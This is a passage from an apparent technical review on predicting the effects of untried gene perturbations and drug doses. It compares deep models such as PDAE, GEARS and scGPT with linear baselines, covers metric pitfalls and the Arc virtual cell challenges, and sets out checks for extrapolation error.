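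The pretrained models' responses were 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect in the wind tunnel and 0.6 to 0.8 times in the light tunnel. Further training improved the wind-tunnel responses to 0.65 to 0.73 times the true effect. It made the light-tunnel responses less accurate by raising them to 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect, so a model that had predicted a change of 1.1 to 1.5 units now predicted 3.0 to 3.9. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* does not solve the problem of getting the scale right.

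## Predicting unseen gene perturbations in real cells

The experimenters chose the hidden features in the light tunnel, so they could check whether a method had found them. Nobody knows the hidden features in living cells, or whether interventions shift them additively, but researchers can still test a prediction by carrying out the new intervention and measuring the result.

Most of the data come from Perturb-seq experiments, which raise (CRISPR activation) or lower (CRISPR interference) the activity of one or two chosen genes in each cell and then count the cell's transcripts. Because sequencing destroys the cell, a method can learn only how populations of cells differ.

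Researchers have tested predictions for untried gene pairs, single genes not perturbed in the training data, and new cell types.

### PDAE on pairs of genes

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* includes tests of PDAE on new pairs from two datasets.

| | Norman | Wessels |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | about 88,600, from the leukaemia line K562 | about 22,800 monocytes, a type of immune cell |
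| Intervention | CRISPR activation | CRISPR interference |
| Perturbations | 236 | 185 |
| Pairs among them | 131 | 158 |
| Average cells per perturbation | about 375 | about 123 |

Each cell has measurements for about 8,200 genes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained on the control cells, all the single-gene perturbations and a quarter of the pairs. They validated on another quarter of the pairs and tested on the remaining half, then repeated the procedure so that each pair was tested exactly once. PDAE therefore learned from about 33 pairs in the Norman data and 40 in the Wessels data. Every test pair met the span rule, because the training data included each of its genes perturbed alone.

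Most genes barely respond to any one perturbation, so an unweighted error mainly measures noise in unaffected genes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore used a weighted mean squared error and a weighted correlation, both of which give more weight to genes with larger changes in expression. For the correlation, they first subtracted the average expression in the dataset from both the true and the predicted profile, so a method gets no credit for predicting that average.

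They compared PDAE with three earlier deep models, scLambda, GEARS and PRESAGE. The last two use prior biological knowledge. The simpler competitors included the average control cell, the average of all cells and two models that add effects directly on the measurements:

- The additive baseline predicts the average under gene 1, plus the average under gene 2, minus the control average.
- Linear regression, the same baseline as in the PDAE simulations, also learns from the training pairs.

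Including pairs in the training data can change predictions considerably. Suppose three single perturbations each raise a transcript by 1 from a control value of 0, and every pair raises it by 1.5. The additive baseline predicts 2 for an untested pair. A linear regression with an intercept, also fitted to the other two pairs, predicts 1.67 because fitting those pairs lowers its estimates of the single effects.

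The last comparison was with a "technical duplicate," which uses half of the real cells under a test perturbation to predict the average of the other half.

On the Norman data, PDAE had better median scores than the earlier deep models and the simple baselines, and roughly the same scores as linear regression. On the Wessels data, its weighted correlation was better than those of GEARS, scLambda and the simple baselines, but comparable to or slightly worse than those of PRESAGE and linear regression. All the methods had similarly poor weighted squared errors on the Wessels data, much worse than the technical duplicate's.

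The Wessels result is arguably the fairer test. Von Kügelgen and colleagues chose PDAE's settings from a handful of manual runs on the Norman data and reused them for Wessels, while the other deep models used their published settings. More tuning might improve PDAE. For example, the loss that encourages a normal distribution had a weight of only 0.0001, so training may have barely enforced the assumption behind the theorem.

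The tie with linear regression suggests that most of PDAE's accuracy on these data comes from adding effects, not from learning hidden features. Unlike linear regression, PDAE predicts the whole distribution of cells, but both metrics compare only average expression, so they do not measure whether it gets the rest of the distribution right.

### How often pairs depart from additivity

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven other deep models on a differently processed version of the Norman data, with 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models were GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (large networks pretrained on the transcripts of many cells), including scGPT and scFoundation. They trained the models on the single genes and half of the pairs, tested them on the other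 62 pairs, and repeated this for five random splits.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no pairs. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to add a linear decoder to them. The other four models, GEARS, CPA, scGPT and scFoundation, were designed for it.

The additive baseline here used log expression, which removes some apparent interactions. In the earlier example of a count equal to 100e^Z, the effects of two knockouts add exactly after taking the logarithm, although they did not add on the raw counts. A linear method on the log scale therefore already handles the simplest kind of nonlinear mixing, which leaves less for a learned encoder to correct.

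Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also counted interactions, meaning departures from additivity. Across 1,000 genes and 124 pairs of perturbations, they found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 values, or about 4%, at a false discovery rate of 5%. About 2.3% of the values were buffering interactions, in which the joint effect had the same direction as the single effects but was smaller than their sum. Only 0.6% were synergistic, with a joint effect larger than the sum.

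To beat the additive baseline, a model has to predict such departures without making other predictions worse. None of the seven models identified interactions better than a model that always predicts the control expression. That model predicts buffering wherever two perturbations push a gene in the same direction, so it gets some interactions right by accident. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly.

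### Genes that nobody has perturbed

A gene not perturbed in training has no measured shift to add, so a method must infer the effect of perturbing it from similar genes. GEARS does this with Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. Foundation models rely on gene relationships they learned during pretraining.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared both approaches with a linear model on three CRISPR interference datasets. If Y contains the average expression of each gene under each training perturbation, the model is

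Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Each row of G represents a measured gene, each row of P represents a perturbed gene, and W connects the two. The vector b is the average over training perturbations. By default, the model represents a perturbed gene by how its expression responded to the other perturbations, so it can predict the effect of perturbing a gene that the laboratory has measured but never perturbed.

No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even b alone. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the gene descriptions learned by scGPT and scFoundation into the linear model, it beat b but did not consistently beat the version with descriptions from the training data. The best approach took P from perturbations of another cell line. P then already included information about the effects of many of the "new" genes in that other line, so the task was closer to transfer between cell types.

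Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also report a simple baseline that beats the leading deep models. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six single-gene datasets. The best overall was a random forest, a nonlinear method that averages many decision trees, using features from Gene Ontology. A random forest using gene descriptions from scFoundation, a large pretrained model, came second. They used default settings for every method, so tuning could change the order. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained model's gene descriptions can be useful even when its own predictions are not.

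*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) likewise reports that every foundation model it tested for perturbation prediction reproduced the overall expression profile, but that their predictions correlated only modestly with the changes caused by particular perturbations. On one dataset, a model that uses language-derived descriptions of gene function made the best predictions for the genes that changed most. The hardest data to predict came from a genome-scale CRISPR interference screen.

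### The dispute over metrics and baselines

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a simple baseline. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS's single-gene predictions with those of a model that predicts no change, a model that spreads linear effects through an estimated gene network, and CPA. The average of the training perturbations is often a stronger baseline. *Systema* found that, across ten datasets, such averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

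An average can do well because many perturbations share some effects. If the shared part of a perturbation's effect has four times the variance of the specific part, a method that predicts only the shared part has a correlation of 0.89 with the true change from control, even though it makes the same prediction for every perturbed gene. Subtracting the average perturbed profile, as in the PDAE test, removes the shared part and shows that the method predicts nothing specific to each perturbation.

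Even with the right baseline, different metrics can rank methods differently. Suppose the specific effects have variance 1, and a deep model predicts each one with an independent error of variance 2. The model's mean squared error is 2, twice that of predicting the average. But its predictions have a correlation of 0.58 with the true specific effects, while the average cannot distinguish between those effects. Dividing the predictions by 3 leaves the correlation unchanged and reduces the squared error to 0.67. A model can therefore contain useful information and still have a higher squared error than the average, only because its predictions are too large.

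*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested a model built on State, the Arc Institute's perturbation model, on simulated cells with known gene regulation. The model distinguished perturbations with an accuracy of 0.962, and its predicted changes for the 20 most relevant genes correlated at 0.704 with the true changes. But its error over all genes was larger than the error from predicting the average perturbed profile.

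The same difficulty arose in the Arc Institute's public competition, where teams predicted the effects of new gene perturbations in a line of human embryonic stem cells. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the scoring combined three measures: mean absolute error, recovery of the genes that changed, and how well the predictions distinguished one perturbation from another. Almost every model had a larger absolute error than the baseline. The rules did not penalize scores below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One team showed that enlarging predictions was enough to raise the score for distinguishing perturbations.

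The winning team combined a pretrained network with statistical features, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. It reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three measures. The team also repeated its predicted profiles because the scoring program required many cells.

Panagopoulos and colleagues show how this repetition distorts a test for changed genes. Suppose a predicted value is higher than 60 of 100 control cells. Counted once, it gives a standardized test statistic of 0.34, which is no evidence of a change. Counted as 100 identical copies, it gives a statistic of 2.61 and a p-value below 0.01, although the copies add no information. In their experiments, 67% of the predicted changes passed the significance threshold. This strongly affected rankings by precision, the share of predicted changes that are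 real. The method ranked first at 50 genes lost first place at the largest cutoff in 87% of comparisons. Rankings by squared error and correlation were much more stable.

Some developers of deep models report gains. According to BiopharmaTrend, the Arc Institute described State in 2025 as the first model of its kind to beat simple linear methods consistently. The institute later concluded from the 2025 challenge that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all metrics. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the tasks and metrics were not identical. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents another deep model, LPM, and compares it with CPA, GEARS and regressions on gene descriptions. When Panagopoulos and colleagues later included LPM in their benchmark, the two random forests ranked above it overall.

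A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out", citing many benchmarks that favour linear baselines and several newer ones whose metrics favour foundation models. It recommends choosing metrics to fit the intended use. For a laboratory ranking candidate genes for an experiment, distinguishing the genes' effects may matter more than predicting every transcript accurately.

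But success at prediction may not carry over to other uses. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* uses model predictions to reconstruct networks of genes that regulate one another. GEARS, CPA and the foundation model Geneformer did not significantly outperform sparse linear regression at this task. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) tests the reverse of prediction, inferring which perturbation caused an observed change in an unfamiliar cell line. GEARS and scGPT performed close to chance.

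### New types of cell

The Arc Institute's next competition focused on transfer between cell types. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) describes six new cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. Teams received unperturbed cells from each line and a list of genes to suppress, but no examples of perturbed cells. They could train on any outside data.

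DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports the results of the Arc virtual cell competition. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 298 already appeared in perturbation data from other cell lines, so the main difficulty was adapting known effects to a new cell type rather than predicting wholly unknown genes. The leading teams whose methods the article describes all started from effects measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones.

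The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Its model used the company's own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines, to which Illumina (2026) attributes its success. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. It used a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined its output with measured effects and corrected it statistically.

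The predictions were too similar across cell lines. Among the ten best models on the validation data, the predicted effects of the same perturbation in different lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured effects had a similarity of 0.55. Measurement noise could explain part of the gap, because it makes even identical effects look different. If similarity behaves like a correlation, and repeated measurements in the same line agreed at 0.8, the underlying similarity would be about 0.69, which is still lower than in any of the ten models.

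The models also predicted too many changed genes. Perturbations in the experiments typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 on the validation data. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

Simple methods are competitive in this setting too. *How Far Can Linear Go?* describes COMPASS, which represents each perturbation the same way across cell lines and adds a linear part specific to each line. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* studies the transfer of one stimulus to an unseen group of cells. On four datasets, its method performed at least as well as deep models such as CPA.

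PDAE's guarantee does not cover new cell types. Suppose perturbing a gene shifts a hidden feature by 1 in training cells and by 3 in a new cell type. PDAE cannot estimate the second shift from unperturbed cells of the new type alone, so it needs a further assumption that connects a cell's initial state to its response.

### Why the deep models gain so little

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the signal may be too weak relative to the noise. Noise in the test data limits how well any method can score. The technical duplicate gives a rough measure of this limit, although a perfect prediction would have only half the duplicate's expected squared error, because the duplicate is also noisy. On the Wessels data, the duplicate scored far better than every method, so noise in the test averages cannot explain the methods' poor squared errors.

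Noise in the training data remains a plausible explanation for PDAE's tie with linear regression. PDAE must encode individual noisy cells, while linear regression first averages hundreds of them. PDAE's lead also disappeared in the simulated noise test as noise increased. A direct test would train both methods on progressively smaller samples of the same cells. If noise explains the tie, PDAE should fall behind as the data become noisier.

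Noise is unlikely to fully explain the poor predictions for new genes and cell types. The 2025 challenge had about 1,000 cells per perturbation and deep sequencing, and models still did not consistently beat naive baselines. In the 2026 final, the models did worst on U-87MG, a brain tumour line. A typical perturbation changed 102 genes in that line, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. If weak signal were the main obstacle, U-87MG should have been easier to predict because its responses were the strongest.

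Interactions between genes would affect both PDAE and linear regression, because both assume that effects add. In the Norman data, interactions seem too rare to cause large errors for most genes, which helps explain why the additive baseline is hard to beat. However, the 4% figure excludes interactions too weak to detect, and the weighted metrics emphasize the genes with the largest changes. Interactions may be more frequent in the Wessels data, which could explain the large gap between every method and the technical duplicate, but so could other errors that the methods share. Counting interactions in the Wessels pairs in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

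Perturbations that fail in some cells can produce a tie even without any interaction. Suppose each of two perturbations works in 70% of cells, independently, and shifts a hidden feature by 1 when it works. Among cells given both, 49% shift by 2, 42% by 1 and 9% not at all. The average shift is 1.4, the sum of the two single averages of 0.7. Linear regression on averages can predict this, but PDAE assumes the same shift in every cell, so its model of the distribution is wrong. If each perturbation worked in only 60% of cells when combined, the average would be 1.2, which would look like a buffering interaction.

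There is little evidence for or against this explanation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove perturbations that failed to change their target gene, and von Kügelgen and colleagues mention limited effectiveness only as something to model in future. With CRISPR interference, researchers can often tell whether a perturbation worked by checking the target gene's transcript count, so they could repeat the comparisons using only perturbations that worked. The Arc Institute chose this technique for its 2025 dataset partly because it allows this check.

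PDAE may also have too little data. The first layer of its encoder has about 17 million weights, or more than 700 for every cell in the Wessels dataset. But large networks can generalize despite such ratios, so experiments that add data are better evidence. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary cells helped only a little, while pretraining on perturbations of another cell line helped consistently. In the 2026 challenge, Illumina's large perturbation dataset may have helped it win by a wide margin, but Xaira, with 37 million cells, did not place ahead of two researchers who had carefully combined public data. More data therefore seem to help mainly when they include relevant perturbations. The teams also used different methods, so it is hard to say how much of Illumina's lead came from data alone.

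## What can be checked before relying on a prediction

Before a laboratory tries a new dose or knocks out a new pair of genes, it can test the assumptions behind a prediction only against the training data. This can show that an assumption is false, but not that it holds outside the tested range. The laboratory can measure how wrong the prediction was only after running the experiment.

Suppose the earlier drug, whose effect levels off once its receptors are full, now does so at a dose of 1, while a second drug keeps shifting the state by exactly its dose. Experiments at doses between −1 and 1 produce the same distribution of A, X and Y for both drugs. A laboratory therefore can't use those data to distinguish them, however many cells it measures.

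To put numbers on this, let V be normal with standard deviation 3, let f(z) = z², and suppose a perfect encoder and 10,000 cells with doses spread evenly between −1 and 1. At dose 3, Rep4Ex-CF predicts an average outcome of 3² + 9 = 18. For the drug that levels off, the true average is 1² + 9 = 10. The usual checks give no warning:

| Check | What it uses | What it reports | Result for the drug that levels off |
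|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, random split | A, X, Y | Error on new cells at familiar doses | No excess error |
| Cross-validation, split by dose | A, X, Y | Error at doses left out of training | Correct averages for doses 0.5 to 1 |
| Moment test | A and the encoder's output | Departures from linear invariance | None |
| Overlap of hidden features | Training states and predicted states | Number of training cells near the predicted states | About 1,600 cells above 3 and 250 above 6 |
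| Refitted models | Predictions from repeated fits | Spread of the predictions | Standard deviation of about 1, from errors in the slope |

### Cross-validation

A random split tests a model on inputs like those it was trained on, so a good score doesn't show that the model will extrapolate well. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives an example in which a straight line fits two datasets about equally well, with root-mean-square errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but extrapolates correctly for one and badly for the other.

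In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026), between 46.0% and 99.6% of test points from random splits fell inside the convex hull of the training points, after the data were reduced to their main directions of variation. To force extrapolation, the paper held out the points with roughly the top 10% of values for one input at a time and retrained every method, giving 183 conditions across eight datasets. On all eight datasets, every method that used a single model scored worse than on the standard splits. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) likewise found large drops in image models' R² when the test images had values of the underlying factors that were missing from training.

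Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest running cross-validation in two ways, one where the held-out values of A overlap with the training values and one where they don't. If the error is much larger without overlap, some key assumption may be false, and transforming A might help. They do not test how well this comparison predicts extrapolation error.

Scoring a model on how well it predicts individual outcomes from the cell state can favour a biased curve, as the section on confounding showed. A laboratory should instead compare the predicted average at each held-out dose with the observed average, because confounding between V and U does not bias the observed average.

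A gap between the two errors can also appear even when every assumption is true. To imitate the step from 1 to 3, the laboratory could train on doses between −1/3 and 1/3 and predict up to dose 1. That leaves a third of the cells and a third of the spread in doses, so the standard error of the slope is about five times as large. The laboratory could estimate how large a gap to expect from the smaller training set alone by simulating data from the fitted model and repeating the split.

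Tests that split the data by intervention are more informative for gene pairs than for doses. The held-out pairs may closely resemble the untested ones, whereas a held-out dose of 0.8 may have little in common with a dose of 3.

Cross-validation can also target rare states instead of unseen doses. *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis* (Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds on its error when the test includes only inputs above a high quantile. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), bounds of this kind depend on the number of rare observations, not the total. In the earlier example, 60 of 10,000 training cells had states above 3, so five-fold cross-validation would test the outcome function there on about 12 cells at a time. This is a weak test, but it covers the part of f that the extrapolated average depends on.

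### Testing linear invariance

The moment test, based on the training penalty Q, checks for departures from linear invariance in the encoder's outputs. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that a rejection means either that the optimization failed or that the model is wrong, but the test can't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't check the outcome regression, so it would miss a common cause of A and Y.

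The test can also miss a violation inside the tested range. Suppose the drug's effect levels off at dose 0.8 instead of 1. About 1,000 cells then have doses between 0.8 and 1, and their states average 0.1 below the line that continues from lower doses. If V has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of that average is 0.095, so the test would usually miss the change. At dose 3, the predicted shift would be 3 but the true shift would be 0.8. If V had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the test would probably detect the problem.

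A stricter version of the test also splits the data by dose. The laboratory uses only the inner doses to train the encoder and fit the line, then checks whether the residuals still average zero at the outer doses. This requires no outcome measurements, so it can use cells whose growth nobody recorded.

### Distance from the training data

Another check is whether the training data contain cases similar to those being predicted. The convex hull of the training data is a poor measure of this because it can include regions with no data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. The paper instead uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. A new point with a low total is far from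 most of the data. The laboratory can set a cutoff at the density below which cross-validation errors became unacceptable.

Schultz and colleagues tried this on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with random forests and with ensembles of support vector machines, neural networks and linear regressions. Points with low density generally had large errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates. The method worked for most of the datasets and models.

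For Rep4Ex-CF, the points to check are the training residuals shifted to the new dose. Their density shows whether the training data cover the states the method predicts, which may differ from the states the dose produces. In the example above, the check uses states centred on 3, but real cells at dose 3 have states centred on 1. For PDAE, the same calculation would have indicated the risk of decoder errors outside the training region.

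Distance from the training data can also overstate the risk of error. Pfister and Bühlmann observe that if an outcome depends on only one input, a point may lie far from the data in every other input without harming the prediction. They propose bounds that account for the shape of the curve. The first-order version assumes that the slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes inside it, and the second-order version assumes the same about curvature.

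The first-order and second-order bounds differ for the drug. Between doses −1 and 1, the average outcome at dose a is a² + 9, with slopes from −2 to 2. The average is 10 at dose 1, so the first-order bounds at dose 3 are 10 − 4 = 6 and 10 + 4 = 14. They contain the true average of 10 and exclude the prediction of 18. But if the drug did not level off, 18 would be correct and these bounds would be wrong. The curvature is 2 throughout the tested range, so both second-order bounds equal 18. Pfister and Bühlmann's extrapolation score divides the distance between the bounds by the standard deviation of the outcome noise. The second-order score is therefore 0, which would normally mean that the data determine the answer. The bounds are useful because they make an assumption explicit, but someone still has to choose which assumption to make.

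### Agreement among refitted models

Refitting a model many times, with different random starting weights or resampled data, shows how much its prediction depends on those random choices. If the refitted models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared uncertainty estimates for networks that predict the energy of carbon atoms. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: resampling the data, changing the starting weights, switching off random units, and saving copies during training. The data contained 4,788 atomic configurations from diamond, graphite and graphene. Outside the training distribution,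 they examined predictions of how a crystal's energy changes as it expands or contracts and how vibrations travel through it. The spread of an ensemble's predictions often stopped growing, or shrank, as the errors grew.

The shared architecture could explain this. Kurniawan and colleagues used tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, so the difference between two networks' predictions will also eventually stop growing, regardless of how the true energy changes.

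Refitting helps in some settings. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses the variance among three independently trained models as an extrapolation score, because their outputs differ under unfamiliar conditions. On one dataset in the 2026 tests with held-out extremes, only an ensemble method that trained ten times per condition stayed near its intended coverage, with 91% of outcomes inside its intervals. Single models did less well. After an adjustment based only on data inside the range, the baselines' intervals covered 77% to 94% of outcomes on five datasets, and the paper's own method covered 42% to 72%.

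The broadest measurements come from classification. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, evaluated ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets of images and text. For each dataset, they compared the models' predicted and true rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means they tend to be reversed.

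Model agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets. The correlation was 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the test images of tissue come from different hospitals and models with higher agreement scores tended to be less accurate. On three datasets that tested a difficult subgroup, such as blond men in a collection where most blond people are women, at most one of the ten checks exceeded 0.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a misleading association and applied it with high confidence.

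These figures may not apply to predicting average outcomes at unseen doses, but they show that a check can work almost perfectly on one kind of shift and mislead on another. The ten checks also need measurements from the new conditions, which do not exist for an untried dose.

### A few observations from outside the range

A small experiment at the new dose can reveal errors that the training data cannot, without measuring growth. Suppose the method predicts that the encoder's outputs will average 3 at dose 3, and the laboratory measures X in 25 cells at that dose. If the drug's effect levels off at 1, the outputs will average about 1, with a standard error of 0.6, which is more than three standard errors below the prediction.

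The laboratory can also use the same 25 cells to correct the prediction, by replacing the extrapolated shift with the measured one and applying the outcome function it learned from 10,000 training cells. This reduces the typical error from 8 to about 1.4. The average growth of the 25 cells would have a standard error of about 2.8, because individual outcomes vary so much. But the correction assumes that the encoder still works at the new dose and that the drug changes only the average state. Growth measurements would help test those assumptions.

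Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, ask what can be achieved with a single unlabelled observation. They divide the hidden features into an invariant part c and a changing part s. The new observation has a familiar c but an s outside the training support, and its label depends only on c. For example, an image of a cow on a beach is still labelled "cow", even if every cow in the training images stood in a pasture.

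This differs from the drug problem, where the dose changes features that affect growth. If the drug changed only s and growth depended only on c, the drug would have no effect on growth. Kong and colleagues' guarantees therefore apply to recognizing something familiar in an unfamiliar setting, not to predicting the effect of a new intervention.

Their guarantee for dense shifts covers changes that can affect every pixel, such as a new camera angle. It assumes that c takes finitely many values and that the mixing function is smooth and invertible. The new s must also lie within a distance of

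D / 2J

from the training support. D is the smallest distance between images of the correct class and images of any other class at the edge of the support, and J is the fastest rate at which an image changes with the hidden features. If D = 12 and J = 3, s may lie up to 2 units outside. For an image to belong to either of two classes, the changes in s needed to reach it from both would have to add up to at least 12/3 = 4. If the true class needs less than 2, the other must need more than 2, so the method chooses the class that requires the smaller change.

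The proof applies the limit J between the training support and the new observation, where there are no training data. If the mixing function suddenly became steeper there, the guarantee would no longer hold, and nothing in the training set would show it.

For sparse shifts, which change only some pixels, the guarantee holds at any distance if the unchanged pixels identify c uniquely and depend on one another closely enough for the method to tell them apart from the changed ones. A new background behind a cow could meet these conditions. Damage to the top stroke of a 7 might not, because the rest of the digit could belong to a 1.

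Experiments on photographs support the distinction between the two kinds of shift. Kong and colleagues added noise to patches of images and applied TENT, an existing method that adapts a classifier to test images. Errors rose steeply with the noise when the patches were large but hardly changed when they were small. They also modified another adaptation method by training the classifier to give more decisive answers on the test images. On corrupted images from 100 classes, this change raised accuracy from 59.1% to 65.1%, while the classifier without adaptation scored 50.3%.

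The simulations with a single new observation are less convincing. With two classes, four invariant features and two changing ones, the method classified 69% to 78% of observations correctly, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the source data. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the standard error is about 6 percentage points. A classifier that knew c could have reached about 98% or more, which suggests the method recovered c only partly.

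In the regression version, the outcome was uniform between 0 and 4. The method's mean squared error ranged from 1.15 to 1.68, while the source-only model's ranged from 1.84 to 11.64. But always predicting 2 would give an expected error of 1.33, and a predictor given c could get below 0.25. The method avoided the source-only model's largest errors, but its error was above 1.33 in five of the six settings.
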